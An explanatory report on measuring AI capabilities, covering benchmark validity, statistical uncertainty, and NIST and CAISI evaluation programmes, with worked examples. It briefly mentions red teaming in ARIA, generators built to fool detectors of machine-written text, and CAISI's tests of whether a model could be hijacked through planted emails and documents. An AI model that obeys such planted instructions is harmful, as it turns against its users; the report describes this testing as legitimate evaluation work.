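JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". JCGM is the joint committee of international bodies that maintains the vocabulary. The definition includes "intended" because an instrument may measure something slightly different. For example, a steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so an engineer who wants its length at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C has to correct the result. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out that analysts therefore have to work out what they will measure and state it at the start of any publication.

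Suppose the engineer's instructions ask for the rod's length but do not mention temperature. A one-metre steel rod grows by about 0.012 millimetres per degree, so it is about 0.12 millimetres longer in a workshop at 25 °C than in one at 15 °C. A better ruler cannot remove this spread, because every length within it fits the instructions. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity.

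A false match rate is well defined if the tester states the threshold, the kind of photographs and the population. The rate can vary widely between populations. In Grother's example, one algorithm's rate was about fifteen times as high for men born in Ghana as for men born in Poland.

"Reasoning" is only loosely defined. It could include proving a theorem, diagnosing a patient and working out who committed the murder in a novel. Nobody has settled how much each should count, or what tools and time the model should have. Two testers can therefore report very different reasoning scores for the same model without either making a mistake. "General capability" is even less well defined, because the list of possible tasks is endless.

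### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long measured vague and disputed things such as ideology, democracy and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem. They adapt a framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier that has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by a word.
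- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see.
- The measurement instruments are the practical tools, such as test items, instructions for graders and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the resulting scores.

The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The tester then lists visible signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and only then decides who will count these signs in the model's output. Linguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice what linguists miss, and crowdworkers are cheaper but need more training. The tester also has to say which outputs the sample represents.

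A separate written definition lets more people take part in the argument. Someone with a disability doesn't need to know how the scoring software works to object that the list leaves out common slurs. If a benchmark has no stated definition, critics have to guess it from the test items.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines a popular benchmark, GSM8K, at each of these stages. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the definition limits it to school problems that need basic arithmetic. The items are short word problems, and the score is the share of final answers that exactly match the key. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators noted that part of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension, and a single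 score cannot separate that skill from mathematical reasoning.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Testers need several kinds of evidence for it:

| Kind of validity | What the tester asks | Example for a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the items look reasonable? | Teachers recognise them as mathematics |
| Content | Do they cover every important part of the concept? | The test includes geometry as well as arithmetic |
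| Ecological | Do they resemble real use? | Some problems contain irrelevant facts, as problems at work do |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast later performance? | High scorers make fewer mistakes in engineering calculations |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same concept? | Another mathematics test ranks the models similarly |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from tests of other concepts? | A vocabulary test ranks the models differently |
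| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers do not neglect skills that the test leaves out |

Face recognition tests need less of this evidence because their items are samples of the job. Software that compares border photographs in NIST's test will do the same task at a border.

### One model, six scores

Even when the definition and the items are fixed, the score depends on how the tester runs the model. Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics problems. On any attempt, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 easy problems and a 30% chance of solving each of 30 harder ones. It never solves the other 10.

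| How the tester runs the model | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 63% |
| Three attempts, at least one of which must be right | 80% |
| Three attempts, all of which must be right | 45% |
| One attempt, with a calculator that doubles the success rate on the harder problems | 72% |
| One attempt, with a token limit that cuts off two-thirds of the answers to the harder problems | 57% |
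| One attempt, with a prompt that leads to answers in a format the scoring program misreads one time in seven | 54% |

If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. For a problem the model has a 30% chance of solving, these are 66% and 3% with three attempts.

Different people need different rows of this table. A programmer who can quickly check whether code works may care most about the 80%. A hospital that needs the right answer every time should look at the 45%. An agency worried about misuse wants to know the most that a determined criminal could get out of the model, so it should allow tools, good prompts and many attempts. That maximum is very hard to measure, because there is always another scaffold to try and a failure may only mean that the tester's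 setup was poor. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers the model rarely gave, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to solve them on any given attempt.

Such differences also occur in practice. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator but did not include it in the benchmark, so testers who leave it out are measuring something slightly different. Bean and colleagues suggest that models instead answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring software to calculate.

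A change of prompt can even alter which model ranks first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier study whose prompts included worked examples. The two sets of rankings agreed fairly well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on four benchmarks where the model wrote its own answer and a program matched it to a label. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

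### Evidence about existing benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticised the use of benchmarks as measures of general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Raji and colleagues think ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE are similar, because they are finite collections treated as measures of general ability. Their makers mostly chose tasks that were easy to obtain, without a theory of what vision or language understanding consists of. DARPA's shared tests, by contrast, covered practical tasks such as transcribing speech, so people could check whether a test matched the job.

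Raji and colleagues object to the sweeping claims that people made from these benchmarks' scores, but they do not deny that the benchmarks are useful. They accept that GLUE could in principle measure something well defined, namely whether a system can apply what it learned from one language task to another.

Raji and colleagues relied on case studies, whereas Bean and colleagues counted how often such problems occur. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They found that:

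- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones.
- 12.3% took all their items from data that happened to be easily available.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

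Only about four in ten of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Convenient data can also introduce problems that are easy to miss. For example, AIME is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies and governments publish outside academic conferences. The review is good evidence that academic benchmarks often have weak foundations, but it does not show whether the tests that CAISI or UK AISI write are any better.

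Desai and colleagues looked for the same weakness in models' scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format distorted the results. Scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often correlated as strongly as scores on two tests of the same kind. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

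Safety tests had the opposite problem. Benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. A benchmark's format was about twice as strong a predictor of which other benchmarks it would resemble as its subject was. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, a shared subject no longer made two benchmarks more alike.

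One of these tests, BBQ, is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to that of reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests, so a developer could improve its bias score by releasing a model that reasons better.

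Some labels did match what the tests measured. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of whether it is too cautious with harmless ones, as their designers intended.

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge does not prove that they are the same ability. Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Models also differ in overall ability, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this. But a buyer who already has a model's knowledge scores would probably learn little from its rank on a typical reasoning test.

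### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST recognises the problem. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured. For instance, developers may claim that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark only measured its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

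NIST's voluntary guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, is currently an initial public draft dated 30 January 2026. CAISI took comments on it until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, published a guide that builds on the draft. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to decide on the purpose of a test, then define what they want to measure, and only then look for a benchmark. It says they should score every model by the same rules, but may vary the prompts if they want to find the best each model can do, because a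 prompt that suits one model may work badly with another. The guide also warns that evaluators who grade automatically may drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily grade, and asks them to check a sample of the machine's grades against human judgments.

This advice would fix many of the faults that Bean and colleagues found, but evaluators would still have to choose what to measure. The guide also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and "human uplift", which is how much better people can do something with a model than without it. Public evaluators need all three kinds of test to judge whether a model is dangerous.

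AI 800-3, which NIST published in February 2026, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the larger universe of similar questions. The two have different uncertainties. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model attempts each one r times. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance in the chance of success from question to question. Then

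standard deviation for benchmark accuracy = √( W / (r × n) )

standard deviation for generalized accuracy = √( (B + W/r) / n )

In the example with 100 mathematics problems, W is 0.117 and B is 0.116, which gives these standard deviations in percentage points:

| Attempts per problem | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Using ten times as much computing to repeat these problems makes the result on them much more precise, but it does far less to show how the model would do on different problems. NIST warns that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

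NIST also demonstrated a generalized linear mixed model on data from 22 frontier models. This method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, much as item response theory does in educational testing. It needs more assumptions than a plain average, but is often more precise. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The models in one set scored about 83% on two tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when a question was repeated. On the logic task, they more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

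Generalized accuracy has a clear meaning only if someone can describe the larger set of questions the test is meant to represent. An evaluator can sample from the travellers who cross a border, but graduate science questions have no comparable population because people write them for the test. Better statistics also cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing, and neither can hidden questions like those in AITE, the test programme NIST launched in July 2026.

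### Narrower quantities or a general factor

One response is to stop claiming to measure broad abilities. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that current benchmarks cannot characterise these abilities, even when testers combine many scores. Narrow scores are more dependable. They often predict results on similar tests of the same task, so a large discrepancy can be a sign of contamination. A government tester could report the share of a specified set of computer networks that a model breaks into, with stated tools and a stated token budget, rather than claim to measure "cyber capability".

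Narrow tasks give the tester something definite to measure, but officials still have to make one decision about the whole model. If the tester does not combine the narrow results, officials will do it in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect. A model may also be dangerous in a way that none of the tasks tests for. Whoever chooses the tasks may again pick the ones that are easiest to build.

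Others accept that scores on different tests rise and fall together, and use this to calculate a general factor. A statistician puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.6 with one another, this sum accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10, or 64%, of the variation. Nobody has to define intelligence first, and the factor can help predict how a model will do on a test it has not taken. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) looks for general scales of ability that can also explain a model's results.

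The factor depends on which models and tests went into it. Adding ten programming benchmarks would make it mostly a measure of programming. The factor also leaves out the other 36% of the variation, which might include one model's unusual skill in virology. It is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, though it is a reasonable summary of overall progress.

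### Effects in use and fitness for a purpose

Testers can avoid some of the argument about abilities by measuring what happens when people use a system. NIST tried this in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which focused on language models. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three levels of testing, in which testers check whether the system performs as advertised, attack it to find weaknesses, and watch people use it in realistic scenarios. According to NIST, a team at CAISI also runs field tests in real workflows and studies how much AI raises productivity.

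Hours saved or mistakes avoided matter more to most people than a reasoning score, but they depend on the users and the workplace as well as the model. Keller and colleagues still list how to define AI-driven productivity in different fields as an open question. Field tests are also a poor way to study catastrophic misuse, since testers can't ethically wait for a real attack to measure the harm. When testers combine several effects into one index, they again have to decide how much each should count. NIST was still exploring how to weight the indicators in ARIA's index and how to carry the uncertainty in each one through to the final result.

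NIST's newest framework, TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2), treats measurement as relative to a purpose. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the initial public draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how organisations can build their own assessments. They test a system through "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts they care about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST similarly intended its outline for a general standard on AI testing to help people design suitable methods for their own systems, not to prescribe particular ones.

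The framework has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". A hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters could use them as follows:

- It states its objective, which is to save doctors' time without leaving out anything a patient needs to know.
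- It defines a serious omission and chooses a sample of past cases.
- It runs the model on them, and doctors record the omissions and the time they spend on corrections.
- It decides what the results justify, perhaps using the model for routine operations but not for patients who take many medicines.

Wallach and colleagues give a theoretical reason for working this way. They argue that an instrument valid enough in one context may not be valid in another, so testers have to recheck it whenever the use changes.

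The main drawback is that results become harder to compare. NIST's face recognition results are useful because every vendor's software is tested on the same photographs. If each hospital designs its own test, a developer can quote the most flattering result, and a hospital that has already decided to buy can choose an easy objective. Many organisations also lack the staff to design a good test. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, worries that such organisations will turn the framework into another checklist and aim for acceptable scores. The draft itself discusses this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

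A public evaluator can keep results largely comparable if it chooses the purpose itself and applies the same test to every model. NIST already does this for face recognition, with separate measures for detectives and licensing offices, whose needs are few and well known. For a frontier model, the evaluator has to pick a few purposes from a very long list, such as testing whether the model could help an untrained person attack a power station. It can then fix the tools, budget and number of attempts for each one. The result would be a narrow measurement that other testers could reproduce, but it would not support a claim that the model is safe in general.

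## NIST's attempt to test general-purpose models on blind data

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which gives general-purpose models narrow tasks and scores them on data that NIST keeps private. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, separately from the NIST unit that tests frontier models for national security risks. At its announcement, AITE had three tests, in which vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) interpret images from quantum physics, genetics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

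### Data providers, model providers and a queue

Organisations can join AITE as data providers or model providers. A data provider brings a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it, and NIST measures leading models on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. One aim of the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July is to use data whose owners do not want to release it. For example, a hospital could have models tested on its scans without publishing the scans. Because the owner still has the data, NIST would have to exclude a data provider's own models from that provider's test.

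In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the US government's category for unclassified information that agencies must still safeguard. The road map lists security adequate for operational CUI data as a feature of the finished programme, so agencies with such data may have to wait.

The programme has four phases. NIST will at first accept very few outside tests and models, while it practises working with outsiders. It will then add a small number to widen the range of tasks, expand to a large number, and keep growing. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation, but it has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the early phases, it will choose datasets that promise a large benefit and are easy to add. It will take models in the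 order they are submitted, which treats developers equally but gives no priority to an important new model.

### The first three tests

| Test | Input | Output | Trials | Metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-dot control | One image and a fixed prompt | Three probabilities | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation | One image and a list of variants | All correct, or some incorrect | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
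| Public safety events | Three video frames and a fixed prompt | Yes or no | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only "Example Model 1", submitted on 1 May. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes it as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. NIST plans to name the models and organisations that enter, so this unnamed model was probably a demonstration.

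A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps individual electrons. To tune one, researchers vary the voltages on its electrodes and plot the electrical response, and they have long relied on intuition to read the plots. The model sees part of a plot and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. Under the test plan from NIST (2026), if the model's probabilities are p₀, p₁ and p₂ and the correct ones are y₀, y₁ and y₂, then

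error for one image = [ (p₀ − y₀)² + (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² ] / 3

An algorithm based on the physics of the devices supplied the correct probabilities, and four experts independently checked the labels. If an image certainly shows one dot and a model answers one-third for each possibility, its error is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3, or 0.22. This is the highest error a model could get by giving that answer for every image. Example Model 1 had an error of 0.27, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30, so it would have done better by ignoring the images and answering one-third each time. When the right answers are clear-cut, random guesses made with complete confidence would have an error of about 0.44. The model did better than that, though perhaps only by favouring a common answer.

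Laboratories read DNA by sequencing it in fragments, aligning these with a reference genome and listing the differences, called variants. In the genome test, the model gets a picture of a small region of the genome and a list of its supposed variants, and must decide whether the whole list is right. In its plan, NIST (2026) counts accepting a faulty list as a miss and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. It averages the two rates so that a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer, which would give it 0% on one rate and 100% on the other.

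Suppose the test has 5,000 faulty lists and 5,000 correct ones, and a model accepts 8% of the faulty lists and rejects 12% of the correct ones. Its average error rate is 10%, and

standard deviation = ½ × √( 0.08 × 0.92 / 5,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000 ) = 0.3 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about twice as far, or 0.6 points each way, which is narrow enough to distinguish this model from another at 12%. NIST calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and rescoring them.

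Example Model 1 had an average error rate of 56.1% (interval 54.9% to 57.2%), worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The model may have consistently misread the images, or the prompt or scoring may be faulty. NIST does not explain the result, and outsiders cannot check because the images are hidden. NIST also chose difficult regions of the genome, so even a good model's score would be a poor estimate of its error rate across a whole genome.

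For the public safety test, NIST uses scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance. The model sees three frames and must say whether they give evidence of an emergency. The plan from NIST (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that real events make up 1% of cases. The score is then

cost = miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = 20 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 1,980

A model that always answered "no" would score 1. One false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 1,980 / 3,000, or 0.66. Example Model 1 scored 0.069, so if NIST used the weights in its plan, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. The interval, 0.031 to 0.104, is about as wide as expected from 180 events, so the score may depend on only about a dozen misses.

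The weights are surprising, because missing a fire seems worse than making a dispatcher look at three pictures. NIST seems to have adapted the formula from a test for recognising people, since the plan still mentions matching a "target individual". If a miss were meant to count 20 times as much as a false alarm, β would be about 5, and a model could score 0.069 by missing 2% of events and raising false alarms in 1% of the other cases. NIST should clarify the weights before anyone uses the scores to choose a product.

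### What the narrow tasks gain and lose

Narrowing the task gives NIST a clearly defined quantity to measure. NIST knows the right answers before the test begins, so it needs no assessors to judge the replies, and it can state how uncertain each score is. It created the test images in April 2026, so a model released the previous autumn cannot have trained on them. This safeguard is weaker if the images come from older public material. The genome plan does not identify whose DNA NIST used.

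These scores are weak evidence of the model's other abilities. NIST warns that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", though it thinks some generalisation may be possible once AITE has many tests. Even hundreds of tests would not be a random sample of what people do with AI, because the selection would depend on who had suitable data to offer. The three tests also involve only a single reply to a set prompt, so they do not cover long tasks that need a scaffold.

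A model may not have to be general-purpose to enter. A small image classifier that ignored the prompt could apparently take the quantum-dot test, and might well win. That result would be useful to a physicist who needs to tune quantum dots, but it would make the leaderboard less useful for comparing frontier models.

### How a closed model could enter

NIST will accept any model that works with AITE's API and meets the evaluation criteria. The test plans specify what the model receives and returns, but not whose computer it runs on. The developer of a closed model could install it on NIST's machines, and NIST's promise to protect submitted models suggests that it is planning for this. But a frontier developer may want stronger protection for its weights than the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) provide.

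NIST could instead send the images to the developer's servers, but then the images would no longer be secret. NIST does not mention a secure enclave in the plans, though one could protect both the images and the weights. It wants to test leading models from industry, so it will have to choose one of these options or find another.

### ARIA's attackers and ordinary users

NIST took almost the opposite approach in its earlier pilot, ARIA 0.1, which added red teaming (deliberate attacks) and field tests with ordinary users to scripted tests of the model. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, argued that people use language models in too many ways for tests with fixed right answers to measure accuracy or harm. They proposed three harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious risks:

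- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a series without revealing later episodes. This represents the problem of keeping dangerous information from users.
- In Meal Planner, it adapts recipes to allergies and diets, which represents the risk that a model serves some groups worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it gives travel advice, which tests whether it confidently invents facts.

Developers of closed models could enter ARIA easily because they kept their applications online and gave NIST access through an API. The agreement with participants covered access credentials as well as software, according to NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*. Each application had to start every session in the same state and answer without human help. NIST planned to share all the test data with participants afterwards, so ARIA lacked AITE's secrecy.

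*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, recording a violation when an application released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. In the annotations that NIST lists as non-calibrated, they found 185 violations, found none in 445 cases, and could not decide in 111. In the 267 calibrated annotations, they found 49 violations. People often found it hard to say what counted as an error, even for TV spoilers and recipes.

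NIST combined the annotators' labels with users' answers to questionnaires in a risk index that runs from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published three examples:

| Application | Scripted tests | Red teaming | Field tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

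In each row, the overall score equals the highest of the other three. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from scripted tests, for which NIST lists eight prompts, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". The same application did much better with ordinary users. NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each performed a different task. A buyer could therefore use the results to see where one product had trouble, but not to choose between products.

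The plan had described a full evaluation with many more testers than the pilot. NIST has since listed a planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, on the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation, which suggests it now wants other organisations to use the method. The results of one ARIA exercise, a two-day red-teaming event in October 2024, reportedly went unpublished because of political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

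### GenAI's contest between writers and detectors

NIST's GenAI programme makes AI systems compete against each other. In a pilot that began in April 2024, some teams built generators, which summarised groups of articles. Other teams built detectors, which judged whether a person or a machine had written each summary. The pilot could include closed models because the generator teams sent NIST their summaries, not their models. NIST used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce summaries for comparison.

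*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) scored detectors partly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written summary as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Some generators fooled most detectors, though some detectors could identify summaries from almost every generator. An average over all the generators would have hidden how much one detector's performance varied. It scored 0.997 against seven sets of summaries from a single team, but 0.497 against four other sets, two of them from that same team.

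A detector with a high AUC can still produce scores that are unsafe to use as probabilities. It can rank every machine-written text above every human one and still give the human texts scores over 50%. A teacher who treated 50% as proof of cheating would then accuse innocent students. Iyer and colleagues therefore also reported Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a detector's probability and the true label.

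NIST (2025) counted 48 valid generator submissions and 348 valid detector submissions, but many teams dropped out. The number of generator teams fell from six to three over two rounds, and the number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to six over three rounds. AUC scores generally rose from round to round, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that detectors improved, although the test sets also changed. Each generator submission covered only ten topics, and the pilot included no text that people and AI had written together. Iyer and colleagues also warn that the pilot could be hard to expand because of the human work and computing it needed.

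Unlike ARIA, GenAI has continued as a series of challenges. By late October 2026, NIST listed new text and image-watermark challenges as under way and was preparing others for images and audio. It had not yet released the evaluation plan for the watermark challenge. The programme now also tests "prompters", who write the instructions for a model. A generator's score still depends on which detectors enter, so a better result in 2026 could mean either better generators or weaker detectors.

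## Putting frontier models on one scale: what government testers have done

AITE keeps the scores for its narrow tasks separate, but the US government's frontier testers have combined many tests into one rating for a whole model. CAISSI published two such ratings in 2026 under its earlier name, CAISI. On 1 May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, rated that model about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. UK AISI also runs a pass-or-fail test in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network.

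### Benchmarks, agents and token budgets

Each report used nine current benchmarks. The July report dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. These are the scores of the two Chinese models and of GPT-5.5, a leading American model at the time:

| Benchmark | Task | Who can see it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known software flaws | Public | – | 21% | 41% |
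| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve 285 hacking puzzles | Public, assembled by CAISI | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | Private, built by CAISI | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | Public | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | Public | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
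| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | – | 79% |
| Three mathematics contests | Solve 143 school-level problems | Public | 96–97% | 96–99% | 96–100% |

"Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. The standard errors are mostly between one and five percentage points, so the two Chinese models are indistinguishable on PortBench.

Both Chinese models nearly match GPT-5.5 on science and mathematics but fall far behind on PortBench and the hacking tests. CAISI highlighted DeepSeek's weak results on the two non-public tests in the May report. Contamination may explain part of this pattern, but the gap is just as wide on the hacking tests, which are public. The tests with wide gaps are also harder, and most require long sequences of actions, whereas the mathematics contests are too easy to reveal much difference between these models.

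CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and used the American ones through APIs. To check its installation of GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. This check serves the same purpose as NIST's validation images in face recognition, but is less exact because it compares total scores instead of individual outputs.

For long tasks, CAISI gave every model the same scaffold, a ReAct agent from Inspect, the open-source testing software that UK AISI develops. A ReAct agent works in a loop: the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and goes round again. At each step it has to read the whole history of the task, so the number of input tokens grows quickly, although most of them are repeats. CAISI therefore limits each attempt by "weighted tokens":

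weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads a million different ones, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. That is within the one-million limit for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified.

The July report also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten long hacking tasks that weren't presented as malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It resisted attempts to hijack it through planted emails and documents better than other open-weight models, but less well than the American closed models. CAISI excluded all these results from its capability score.

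### Item response theory

A plain average of the benchmark scores would be unfair to any model that took only the harder tests. CAISI avoids this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In one common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

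Take a task with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5. For a model with ability 1, −a(t − b) is −1.5 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.75. Since exp(0.75) is 2.12, the chance of success is 1/3.12, or 0.32. A model with ability 2 has a chance of 0.68. Other tasks would give different chances:

| Task | Ability 1 | Ability 1.5 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| a = 1.5, b = 3 (harder) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
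| a = 0.5, b = 1.5 (less discriminating) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

A tester starts with only a record of which models solved which tasks. Software then searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that make this record most probable. Testers can place a model on the scale even if they ran it on only some of the tests, because other models have results on both those tests and the missing ones. DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate of this kind, since CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles.

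CAISI sets a to 1 for every task because this version is simple and predicts results well. However, this treats all tasks as equally informative. A repair task whose tests reject some correct answers, like the faulty ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, is a poor measure of ability, and its true discrimination would be low. With a fixed at 1, it has as much influence as a sound task of the same difficulty.

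For the May report, CAISI fitted the method to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older tests that the newest models no longer take. It gave each of the five subject areas equal weight. It then converted abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The ratings, with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | Rating |
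|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, by only 51 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points, so the two models may be equally able.

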